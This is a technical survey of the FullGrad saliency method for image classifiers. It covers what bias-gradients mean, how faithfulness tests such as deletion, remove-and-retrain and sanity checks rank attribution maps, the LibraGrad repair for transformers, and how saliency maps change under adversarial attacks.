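Srinivas and Fleuret's research institute, Idiap, released their code as *Full-Gradient Saliency Maps*. It includes two variants of FullGrad. SimpleFullGrad leaves out the biases and adds up the layers' gradient maps. SmoothFullGrad keeps the biases but averages the gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does for the input-gradient. The code automatically checks the full-gradient equation when a user loads a network into the standard method, but not for the variants, which have no exact decomposition.

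SimpleFullGrad omits the biases that motivated FullGrad. If each channel is rescaled separately, as in the published formula, the size of the bias cancels out, so any channel with a non-zero bias gives the same grid in both methods. Most of the practical difference between the two methods depends on how a program groups the channels when it rescales them.

### What a score for an internal bias can mean

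A list of full-gradients is too long to read. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the convolutional layers of VGG-16 have about 13.5 million bias-gradients, 90 times the number of pixel values. One of the NeurIPS referees remarked that a list of all the network's activations could also be called an explanation, though not a useful one. The bias terms have to be mapped back onto the image to be useful, and it is not obvious what a bias term means there.

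The referee gave an example in which the answer is misleading. Let $y = 10 - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - x)$. With $b = 5$ and $x = 2$, the output is 7, the sum of 2 from the pixel, −5 from $b$ and 10 from the outer constant. Raising $x$ raises $y$, but drawing the −5 at the pixel's position makes the total there −3, so the pixel appears to count against the output. Taking the absolute value of each term avoids the wrong sign but discards all sign information. The pixel then scores 7, of which 5 comes from the constant $b$.

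Srinivas and Fleuret's defence is that each unit responds to a patch of the image, called its receptive field, and patches matter in ways that single pixels don't. A bicycle remains recognisable if any one pixel is missing, but not if a whole wheel is. In a talk, Srinivas (2019) described bias-gradients as capturing the "importance of a pixel at multiple receptive fields". The paper adds that each bias-gradient in a convolutional layer depends only on the patch around its position. That is true of the unit's input $z_i$, but the derivative $\partial f/\partial z_i$ also depends on which units in later layers are on, which the rest of the image influences.

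The defence is right about the derivative but wrong about the bias. In the two-pixel network, the bias-gradient of unit 1 for logit A is −1 for every image that turns the unit on, whether through $x_1$ or $x_2$ and however strongly. This value is the product of the logit's derivative with respect to the unit's input, which is 1, and the unit's bias of −1, which sets its threshold at 1. The derivative reflects how the network treats this image, but the bias is the same for every image, so only the derivative gives the reader any information about what is in the image.

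Two networks can compute the same function with different bias terms. For example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ and $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ give identical outputs for every $x$, but at $x = 0.5$ the first has bias-gradients of 1 and −1, while the second has a single bias-gradient of 0. Full-gradients therefore violate implementation invariance, an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues that networks with identical outputs should receive identical explanations. A similar problem can arise in real networks when engineers merge a batch normalisation layer into the convolution before it, which leaves the outputs unchanged. A referee asked whether the explanation would also stay the same, and under the published formula it may not. If the convolution has its own bias, the separate layers produce two bias-gradient grids per channel that become identical after rescaling. The merged layer produces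 only one, so merging halves that layer's weight in the map.

Grabska-Barwińska's experiments show how much the division between pixels and biases can differ between two large classifiers that are almost equally accurate. She gave a ResNet-50 a photograph of a gazelle, and its logit for "gazelle" was 18.3. The pixel terms added up to 1.12, and the biases supplied the other 17.2, or 94% of the logit. In a version she had retrained without biases, the pixel terms supplied the entire logit of 20.2 for the same photograph.

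Grabska-Barwińska noted that a complete decomposition can start at any layer, not only at the pixels. The logit equals the sum of that layer's activations multiplied by their derivatives, plus the bias terms of the layers above. In the two-pixel network, logit A is also $h_1 + h_2 = 1.5 + 0.5$, with no bias terms left over. On VGG-16, she found that maps made from hidden activations marked the regions that mattered to the network more accurately than maps made from biases, at every layer. She concluded that FullGrad's good test results came from combining many layers and had little to do with the exact decomposition.

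The objection therefore holds when the bias-gradients are taken to describe the image, but it is less serious for the FullGrad map, because rescaling removes most of what the biases contributed. A bright area in the map is best read as a place where the logit is sensitive to many of the units that respond to that part of the image, at several scales. The map doesn't show how much the area contributed to the logit, or whether it counted for or against the class.

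## How FullGrad performs in tests of faithfulness

A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depends on. The full-gradient equation does not show how faithful the FullGrad map is, because the map discards much of what the equation accounts for. Researchers therefore have to test it, which is difficult because they have no known correct map to compare it with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew which pixels mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance.

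Comparing a saliency map with outlines that people draw around objects doesn't show whether the map is faithful, because the classifier may rely on the background. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) object in *F-Fidelity* that such annotations record how a person understands the image, which may not match how the model reaches its decision. Most tests therefore work indirectly, by changing the image or the network and checking whether the output or the map changes as it would if the map were faithful.

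### Removing pixels

The most common test removes or restores pixels in order of saliency and plots the class score as a curve. The deletion version removes the most salient pixels first, and the score should drop quickly if the map is faithful. The insertion version starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the most salient pixels first, and the score should recover quickly. The area under the curve summarizes the result of each version. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get one faithfulness score per method.

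An image can't have a missing pixel, though, so the tester must put some other value in its place. The choice matters even in the two-pixel network, which prefers class A for the image $(1, 0.5)$:

| Change to the image | Logit A | Logit B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| $x_1$ becomes black (0) | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ becomes grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| $x_2$ becomes black (0) | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| $x_2$ becomes grey (0.5) | 2.0 | 1.8 |

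Blacking out $x_1$ produces a tie, while turning it grey makes the network choose B. Blacking out $x_2$ raises logit A by a quarter, while turning it grey changes nothing because it was already grey. The choice of replacement also affects results for real classifiers. In a case study on breast MRI scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that Grad-CAM and a method based on attention weights did best at deletion, but which of the two came first depended on the replacement.

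A more serious flaw is that removing pixels produces images unlike anything in the training data. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, and most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar. They also took an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while the uninformative features were being removed, so a completely wrong ranking scored well on the test.

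Deletion and insertion can also give conflicting results. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases, tested two Grad-CAM variants on 200 photographs of leaves. On insertion, where higher is better, they scored 0.932 and 0.925, against 0.902 for a random order. On deletion, where lower is better, they scored 0.356 and 0.340, both worse than the random order's 0.225. The paper attributes this to the leaf filling the frame, which leaves plenty of diseased texture after the map's brightest area is removed. That is plausible, but random deletion also scatters holes over the whole leaf, and those holes may be what damages the prediction. *AgroVisNet* treats insertion as the more informative test. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which studies networks that outline objects, takes nearly the opposite view. It found that insertion tended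 to favour broad maps and declined to rank methods by insertion alone.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to deal with the unfamiliar images. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the most salient pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A better map should make accuracy fall further. ROAR takes a lot of computation. To test 18 saliency methods on three datasets, Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

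In the 2018 results, the input-gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels at every removal level from 10% to 90%. SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients. Squaring alone made the basic methods slightly better than random. This is relevant to FullGrad, which also ranks pixels by magnitude and ignores the sign.

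Retraining creates a new problem, because the network being tested is no longer the one that the map explains. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network used only one, the retrained network can learn to use the other, so accuracy won't fall when the first is removed, even though the map was right. The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the class, for instance if it has the shape of the object.

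The test also rewards blur. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, start from a theorem of information theory. Let $A$ be a map, $X$ the image, and $Z$ the model together with the saliency method. If $\tilde{A}$ is a version of the map that someone has processed without access to the image or the model, then

$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Blurring a map therefore can't make it more informative about the model. Yet blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. In ROAD, a variant of ROAR meant to reduce such confounds, it did so in 78 of 81.

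The likely reason is the shape of the removed regions. On a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half the pixels at random, and the retrained network still reached 71% accuracy. When they removed half of the image as a single random rectangle, accuracy fell to 28%. Neither procedure uses any information about the model. Consistent with this pattern, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had earlier reported no drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, until 70% of the pixels had been removed using Integrated Gradients. Smoothing the paper's own maps also improved their score to about the level of Grad-CAM.

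### The 2019 FullGrad experiments

Srinivas and Fleuret tested the FullGrad map with a version of each procedure. They first tried ordinary deletion on ImageNet with a VGG-16 network, replacing the most salient pixels with black. For several saliency methods, this changed the output about as much as removing random pixels did. Srinivas and Fleuret attributed this to the sharp edges that scattered black pixels create, which disturb the network wherever they are, so a method could score well just by marking scattered pixels as salient.

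They therefore reversed the test and removed the least salient pixels. With a good map, this should change the output as little as possible, so artifacts count against a method instead of for it. They measured the absolute fractional change in the network's output for its most confident class. In the two-pixel network, the FullGrad map for A is $(1, 0)$, so the test removes $x_2$ first. Blacking it out changes logit A by 25%, whereas blacking out $x_1$ would change it by 100%, so the map passes.

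In the reversed test, which removes the least salient pixels, FullGrad changed the output of a VGG-16 with batch normalisation less than Grad-CAM, the input-gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and random removal did on the ImageNet validation set. Srinivas and Fleuret say only that the reversal partly separates the effect of artifacts from the effect of removing important pixels, and that caution is justified. Removing pixels according to a smooth map takes out whole patches of background, while using a noisy map leaves scattered holes, so the reversed test favours smooth maps whether or not they are faithful. FullGrad's lead over Grad-CAM, whose maps are also smooth, is therefore better evidence of faithfulness than its lead over the input-gradient.

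The other experiment was remove-and-retrain on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a 9-layer VGG network and three runs per setting. The baselines were Grad-CAM, the input-gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad-Squared, which was one of the best methods in the 2018 study. Removing the pixels chosen by FullGrad lowered the retrained network's accuracy most. Srinivas and Fleuret warned that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues, along with features that the original network had ignored. The later work on blur also casts doubt on the result, since a FullGrad map is largely a sum of coarse grids enlarged to the size of the image. Song and colleagues did not test FullGrad, so it is unknown how much of its advantage comes from smoothness.

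Both experiments used images from standard datasets and changed them only by removing pixels, so neither tested adversarial images. The results are evidence that FullGrad ranked pixels well for two networks on ordinary photographs, but they don't show how the map behaves after an attack.

### Randomising the network or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) set a more basic requirement, that a map explaining a trained network should change when the network does. In their parameter check, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the map with the original at each stage. In their label check, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

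The input-gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which produces convincing pictures without a trained model. For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized if the maps kept their signs, but stayed well above zero if absolute values were used. In the absolute-value maps, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

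The split matters for FullGrad because its first term is the absolute value of gradient times input, which can hide a change, as the two-pixel network shows. Logit A is $h_1 + h_2$, and its pixel terms at $(1, 0.5)$ are $(3, -0.5)$. Suppose that randomising the top layer turns the logit into $-h_1 + 0.5h_2$. The pixel terms become $(-1.5, -1)$, so the first pixel now counts against the class. Taking absolute values and rescaling turns both maps into $(1, 0)$. Such matches are common with only two pixels, but absolute values also remove the sign in a large network.

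Srinivas and Fleuret responded to the parameter check with their argument about sensitivity to parameters rather than with an experiment. That argument holds for the full-gradients but not for the final saliency map.

A saliency method can fail the check because of the task it is tested on. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that most ImageNet photographs contain one centred object. A random network may respond to that object simply because the photograph contains nothing else, so its map can resemble the trained network's. They built a task with two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only one determined the label. On this task, Guided Backpropagation passed as clearly as the input-gradient did, highlighting the relevant picture for the trained network and both pictures for a random one.

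Passing the check can also mean little. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, one of the similarity scores in the original study. For matching patches of two maps $A$ and $B$, it multiplies a factor that compares their average values by a factor that compares their patterns. The second factor is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

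where cov is the covariance, var the variance and $c$ a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, their covariance is zero and the score is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. The check therefore favours noisy methods, and gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the weights in the upper layers change. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain lake surface, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the patch should stay dark in the map. In their own occlusion test, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the input-gradient, although it had done worse in the parameter check. They conclude that the check shouldn't be used to rank methods or be the only reason to keep or discard one.

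A newer version of the check compares the calculations behind the maps instead of the maps themselves. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a distribution over paths from the output to the pixels and measures how much this distribution changes when the weights are randomised. A map can still look similar after the calculation behind it has changed completely. On a vision transformer, one method's maps kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after full randomisation, even though the distribution of paths had changed about as much as it differs between unrelated random networks.

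### Later comparisons and a test of the tests

FullGrad did well in a later comparison by Rattenberry (2022), an undergraduate thesis titled *Evaluation of Feature Attribution Methods in Interpretable Machine Learning*. Rattenberry relabelled a collection of chest X-rays so that a watermark alone determined the class. A network with near-perfect accuracy then had to be using the watermark, so the correct explanation was known. Rattenberry measured how well maps from FullGrad, Grad-CAM and three related methods overlapped the watermark on ResNet-34 and VGG-16. FullGrad appeared to be the most precise, especially after a threshold removed its faint, scattered areas. The result is useful because it doesn't depend on removing pixels, but it concerns one compact mark and leaves out the input-gradient and Integrated Gradients.

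Broader comparisons rarely have a single winner. On a vision transformer, *Playing the Network Backward* found that its own method agreed best with outlines of the objects, scoring 0.711 against 0.644 for the best earlier method. But AttnLRP did best on the test that removes the most salient pixels, scoring 6.43 against 7.48 for the new method, where lower is better. AttnLRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. Other methods did best at placing the brightest point on the object and at staying stable under small changes to the image. The main table leaves out FullGrad, so its rank in this comparison is unknown.

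When tests disagree, one way to choose between them is to check which ones correctly rank maps whose order is already known. Zheng and colleagues made such maps by replacing increasing shares of SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM maps with random noise, from none to all. They then checked whether each test ranked the maps from least to most noise.

The F-Fidelity test fine-tunes the classifier once on images with random parts missing, so that holes are no longer unfamiliar. The random masks don't depend on any saliency map, so the fine-tuned classifier can't learn to infer the class from the shape of a map. During the test, F-Fidelity removes only a random share of the most salient pixels, and never more than were missing during fine-tuning. R-Fidelity also removes a random share of the salient pixels, but without the fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation with the known order for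 ResNet classifiers on two datasets, where −1 means a perfect ranking and +1 a completely reversed one.

| Test (most salient pixels removed) | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal without retraining | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| Remove-and-retrain | −0.66 | 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
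| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Remove-and-retrain ranked Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the reverse of their known order, and F-Fidelity was the only test whose ranking correlated positively with that order. When the tests removed the least salient pixels instead, all four ranked the maps perfectly, even without retraining.

That seems to support Srinivas and Fleuret's 2019 choice, but artifacts could produce the same result. A noisier map spreads the removed pixels more widely, which does more damage. This makes bad maps look good when the most salient pixels are removed first, and bad when the least salient are removed first. Knowing the order doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because adding noise makes a map both less faithful and less smooth. F-Fidelity also explains a fine-tuned copy of the network rather than the original.

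### Why the decomposition fails on transformers

The networks in the 2019 experiments consist of layers for which the full-gradient equation holds. Transformers, which now handle much of image recognition, contain operations that break it. The proof of the equation relies on scaling: if the image and all the biases grow by a factor $k$, so does the output. Suppose that $f_1$ and $f_2$ both have this property. Then

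$$f_1(kx; kb)\,f_2(kx; kb) = k^2 f_1 f_2, \qquad \frac{f_1(kx; kb)}{f_2(kx; kb)} = \frac{f_1}{f_2}$$

The derivative with respect to $k$ at $k = 1$ is the sum of all the pixel and bias terms. This sum is $2f_1f_2$, twice the output, for the product and zero for the quotient. Mehri and colleagues proved both results.

The hidden units of the two-pixel network provide a numerical check. At $(1, 0.5)$ they have the values $h_1 = 1.5$ and $h_2 = 0.5$:

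| Term | $h_1 h_2$ | $h_1 / h_2$ | $h_1 / h_2$, with $h_2$ treated as a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel $x_1$ | 2.5 | −2 | 4 |
| Pixel $x_2$ | −1.25 | 7 | 1 |
| Bias of unit 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Bias of unit 2 | 0.75 | −3 | 0 |
| Sum of terms | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Actual output | 0.75 | 3 | 3 |

Layer normalisation is the most important case of division. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a list of values and divides by their spread:

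$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

It computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from each image, whereas batch normalisation uses fixed values after training. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Differentiating as before shows that the terms sum to the output multiplied by $\varepsilon/(\sigma^2 + \varepsilon)$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the sum is about a hundred-thousandth of the output, and it approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

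Attention, the operation that lets one part of an image influence another, multiplies values by weights that the network also computes from the image. Activation functions such as GELU multiply their input by a gate that depends on the same input. The equation fails in these cases too, though not by an exact factor of two, because the weights and gates don't scale with the image.

### LibraGrad's repair

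Mehri and colleagues restored the equation by changing the backward pass, without altering the network's predictions. Their method, LibraGrad, treats the attention weights, the gates in the activation functions and the denominator in layer normalisation as constants when it computes gradients. When two branches that both satisfy the equation are multiplied, it halves the gradient of each. In the table above, halving the terms for the product gives the correct total of 0.75, and treating $h_2$ as a constant gives the correct total of 3 for the quotient.

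The repaired results are no longer the network's true derivatives. In the quotient, raising $x_1$ lowers the output, and the true derivative is −2. The repaired value, +4, correctly accounts for the size of the output but gives the wrong direction for the response, because it ignores the effect of $x_1$ on the denominator. Similarly, a LibraGrad map of a transformer shows what makes up the output for a given pattern of attention, but not how changing the image would shift that pattern.

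The main experiments use FullGrad+, which differs from the 2019 method. It sums gradient times input at every layer, not only at the pixels, along with all the bias terms. Even in a network that satisfies the equation, the total does not equal the logit, because each layer's terms count much of the same output again. In Grabska-Barwińska's results on VGG-16, hidden activations located the important regions better than biases did, which suggests a reason FullGrad+ might still work well.

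Mehri and colleagues tested the repair on eight families of architecture. For ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, they also used 1,000 random images from each of four datasets: ImageNet, a harder collection of ImageNet variants, medical X-rays and photographs of pets. The test covers up parts of the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and measures how far the network's accuracy falls, counting its original predictions as correct. A higher score means that the map ranked the influential parts nearer the top.

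| Method on ViT-B | Average score before repair | Average score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 26.9 | – |
| Gradient times input | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| GenAtt (combines attention and gradients) | 53.4 | 55.2 |
| AttCAT (combines attention and gradients) | 49.4 | 61.8 |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 62.8 |

Before the repair, FullGrad+ scored below methods designed for transformers. Afterwards it had the highest average, though AttCAT scored slightly higher on ImageNet alone (63.5 against 63.1). The test doesn't retrain the network, so the covered images are unfamiliar to it, a weakness shared by other deletion tests.

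The table also shows that restoring the equation is not enough to make a good map. Gradient times input gained only 1.1 points from the repair, and on the X-rays it fell from 25.5 to 21.6. FullGrad+ gained 14.7 points on average and improved on all four datasets. Both methods use the same repaired gradients, so most of the difference must come from the hidden-layer and bias terms that FullGrad+ adds.

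## What the maps show when a perturbation changes the predicted class

When an attack changes the predicted class from A to B, a saliency map of the attacked image can explain logit A, logit B or the difference between them. The three maps can highlight different pixels, so a study's findings may depend on which output its maps explain.

In the two-pixel network, the image $(1, 0.5)$ has logits of 2.0 for A and 1.8 for B. Suppose that an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1. The gradient of the logit difference $S_A - S_B$ is $(0.6, -2.2)$, so the fast gradient sign step lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$, giving $(0.9, 0.6)$. Logit A is now 1.6 and logit B is 1.68, so the network chooses B. Each pixel's share of the change is its derivative multiplied by its perturbation:

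| Cause | Change in logit A | Change in logit B | Change in A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.9 | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.06 |
| $x_2$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | −0.10 | +0.12 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.40 | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The first pixel causes most of the fall in logit A, but it lowers logit B almost as much, so it changes the difference between them only slightly. The second pixel lowers A and raises B, and it accounts for 0.22 of the 0.28 change in the difference. B becomes the predicted class even though its logit fell. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) found that attacks on real networks similarly promote some activations and suppress others, mainly in image regions characteristic of particular classes.

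A map of the predicted class misses the second pixel's role. The pixel terms are 3 and −0.5 for A before the attack, and 2.16 and 0.72 for B after it. The first pixel has the larger term in both cases, so the FullGrad map is $(1, 0)$ for both images. For the logit difference, the terms are 0.6 and −1.1 before the attack and 0.54 and −1.32 after it, so the map is $(0, 1)$ for both images. This map highlights the pixel that did most to change the class, but it is the same for the clean image, so it shows where the decision is sensitive and not whether the image has been attacked.

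If the class stays fixed, the pixel values change but the full-gradients do not, because both hidden units are on at $(1, 0.5)$ and at $(0.9, 0.6)$, so the two images lie in the same linear region.

### Gu and Tresp's near-identical maps

The same thing can happen in a large network. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs with the fast gradient sign method, the Basic Iterative Method and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They drew maps of the clean and attacked images, each for the class the network predicted. The maps of a clean image and its attacked versions looked the same with every existing saliency method they compared.

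Gu and Tresp argue that the explanation should change when the network's decision does, though one could call it a strength that the maps still find the object after the attack. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) also holds that a map should change significantly when an attack changes the class, and stay stable under small perturbations that don't. Lim, Lee and Kim (2021) pursue nearly the opposite goal in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*. They learn a map from a batch of noisy copies of the image, and count it as a success that maps of attacked images retrieve the original class. Such a map describes how the network treats images close to this one, which may be useful, but it does not explain why the network got this image wrong.

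The two-pixel example suggests that the unchanged maps need not be wrong, since the first pixel is the largest contributor to logit A before the attack and to logit B after it. But the maps don't show why one logit is higher than the other, so Gu and Tresp seem to have been right to want another kind of map.

Gu and Tresp's remedy starts from Guided Backpropagation, which earlier work had criticized for giving much the same map whatever the class. They checked this on photographs containing several kinds of object, using a VGG-16 fine-tuned on the PASCAL VOC dataset. For any two classes present in a photograph, the maps had almost exactly the same pixels switched on, but their average values differed by up to 80%. The usual rescaling for display hides that difference. To bring out what is specific to class $k$, they divide each map by the sum of its values, subtract the map of another class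 $m$, and keep the positive part:

$$D^k = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s^k}{|s^k|} - \frac{s^m}{|s^m|}\right)$$

They do this separately for red, green and blue, because the network's sensitivity to each colour can vary from class to class. The resulting maps changed in response to attacks. In one photograph of a vulture, the map highlighted the head when the attack failed, and the wings when the attack succeeded and the network predicted "kite".

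Gu and Tresp also took images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack, perturbed the pixels that each map ranked highest, and measured the network's accuracy. If a map highlights the pixels behind the mistake, perturbing them should weaken the attack. The subtracted maps restored more accuracy than any other method, but perturbing too many pixels lowered accuracy again because it destroyed the object itself. Gu and Tresp don't propose this as a defence. The comparison between methods is more informative than the recovery alone, which is weak evidence because the Carlini-Wagner attack is designed to make the smallest perturbation that works, so even a crude disturbance may undo it.

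The movement of the maps is weaker evidence, because the subtraction itself produces some of it. In the two-pixel network, Guided Backpropagation gives the ordinary gradient, since no negative signal reaches a hidden unit. The absolute gradients are $(3, 1)$ for A and $(2.4, 1.2)$ for B, which become $(0.75, 0.25)$ and $(0.67, 0.33)$ when each is divided by its sum. Before the attack, the map for A minus B is $(0.08, 0)$, and after it, the map for B minus A is $(0, 0.08)$. The bright spot moves from the first pixel to the second although neither gradient has changed. In general, the positive parts of $k$ minus $m$ and $m$ minus $k$ never overlap, so if the two classes swap ranks, the map has to move to different pixels, whether or not the network is using different parts of the image.

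Normalising the maps also loses information about the size of the gradients. The true gradient of the logit difference is almost four times as large at the second pixel as at the first, but the normalised maps differ by 0.08 at both.

### Studies in which the maps moved

Other researchers found clear movement, most of them using Grad-CAM. Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018), in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, analysed the 38,245 ImageNet validation images that an InceptionV3 network classified correctly. They took one gradient step towards the class that the network considered least likely, which changed the prediction for 74.1% of the images. Grad-CAM gives this network a map of 8 by 8 cells. They selected the brightest cells before and after the attack and computed intersection over union, the number of cells in both selections divided by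 the number in either:

| Brightest cells selected | Overlap when the attack succeeded | Overlap when the attack failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.574 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 0.490 | 0.677 | 0.187 |
| 20 | 0.609 | 0.766 | 0.157 |
| 30 | 0.676 | 0.807 | 0.131 |

The maps moved even when an attack failed, but they moved more when it succeeded. After successful attacks, the maps still had roughly three of their five cells in common with the originals, an overlap about ten times the 0.04 expected from two random selections of five cells. Before any attack, the maps of the images on which attacks succeeded already matched the object's position less well than those of the other images, with an overlap of 0.647 against 0.701. The extra movement may therefore partly reflect which images are easy to attack.

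Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, tested five networks trained to recognise 50 people's faces. They computed fast gradient sign perturbations on a ResNet50 and applied them to all five. They measured how much the Grad-CAM maps moved using $(1 - \mathrm{SSIM})/2$, which is 0 for identical maps and 0.5 for maps with no structural similarity. Average movement increased with the strength of the attack in almost every case, and they concluded that networks fail because the region they rely on shifts.

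Their own figures count against that conclusion. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, XceptionNet's accuracy was 92.56%, the same as without an attack, but its maps had already moved by 0.162. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, its accuracy was 56.41% and its maps had moved by 0.280. So more than half of the movement occurred before the network lost any accuracy. VGG16 had the most stable maps at $\epsilon = 0.1$, with a movement of 0.127, but the borrowed perturbations only reduced its accuracy from 91.89% to 89.86%. Its stability is therefore little evidence of how maps behave under successful attacks, and doesn't corroborate what Gu and Tresp saw in the same architecture.

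### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the same attack on the same network can appear to leave the map in place or disrupt it, depending on which class the map explains. In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and drew separate maps for the predicted class, the true class and the wrong class that the attack produced. After a PGD attack, which changes every pixel slightly, the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class stayed in the same region. The map for the true class was badly distorted, while the map for the wrong class came to resemble the original map for the true class.

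Kotyan and Vargas found a different pattern for an attack that changes a few pixels strongly. The map for the true class barely changed, but the map for the wrong class shifted towards the altered pixels or away from them. They judged all this from example images, without measuring it, so their results show what can happen but not how often.

The saliency method matters too. Nielsen and colleagues computed maps of the same image for several different classes and found that, of seven methods, only Grad-CAM clearly distinguished between them. If a method gives nearly the same map for every class, a change of class cannot alter the map much. In a student project, Liu, Liu and Hosseini, in *Analyzing the Effect of Adversarial Inputs on Saliency Maps*, compared three methods on the same targeted attacks. They used AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and explained the predicted class before and after:

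| Method | Rank correlation between the maps | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.080 | 0.689 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.288 | 0.999 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.602 | 0.895 |

Grad-CAM maps changed most by both rank correlation and SSIM. SmoothGrad maps changed a great deal by rank correlation but almost not at all by SSIM, so a researcher could report that SmoothGrad is sensitive or insensitive to attacks depending on the measure they chose. Guided Backpropagation maps had a high rank correlation, which fits Gu and Tresp's observation that these maps hardly react to attacks.

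Stronger attacks generally change the maps more. When Wu and colleagues repeated their attack step, the overlap for successful attacks fell from 0.451 after one round to 0.277 after two and 0.209 after three. By the third round, however, the altered images looked clearly different from the originals, so the attacks were no longer imperceptible. Attack strength can't explain the whole disagreement, because Kotyan and Vargas saw opposite results for two classes under the same attack.

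The effect of the layer is harder to judge. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, while Guided Backpropagation goes back to the pixels, so comparing the two changes both the method and the layer. Chakraborty and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps at every layer but compared them only by eye.

Some studies find little movement in the maps because of how they measure it. Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, attacked an EfficientNetV2B0 network on 189 ImageNet images. Its accuracy fell from 89.94% to 58.73% under the fast gradient sign method and to 45.50% under the Basic Iterative Method. They tested two gradient methods and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image. For each map, they measured how much the top 15% of pixels overlapped with an outline of the object made with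 Segment Anything, an image-segmentation model.

| Method | Overlap without attack | Fast gradient sign | Basic Iterative Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.66% | 33.67% | 32.75% |
| SmoothGrad | 19.83% | 19.63% | 19.46% |
| LIME | 24.78% | 24.57% | 24.63% |

Nur and Sadat concluded that these methods, combined with such metrics, do not reveal adversarial influence. The maps may still have changed, because a bright area can move from a bird's head to its tail without changing its overlap with the bird. The averages also include images on which the attack failed. Under the Basic Iterative Method, the number of correctly classified images fell by 84, from 170 to 86. If only the maps for those 84 images had moved, their overlap would have dropped by about 4.3 points on average, which is more than twice the 1.9 points in the table but still a modest change.

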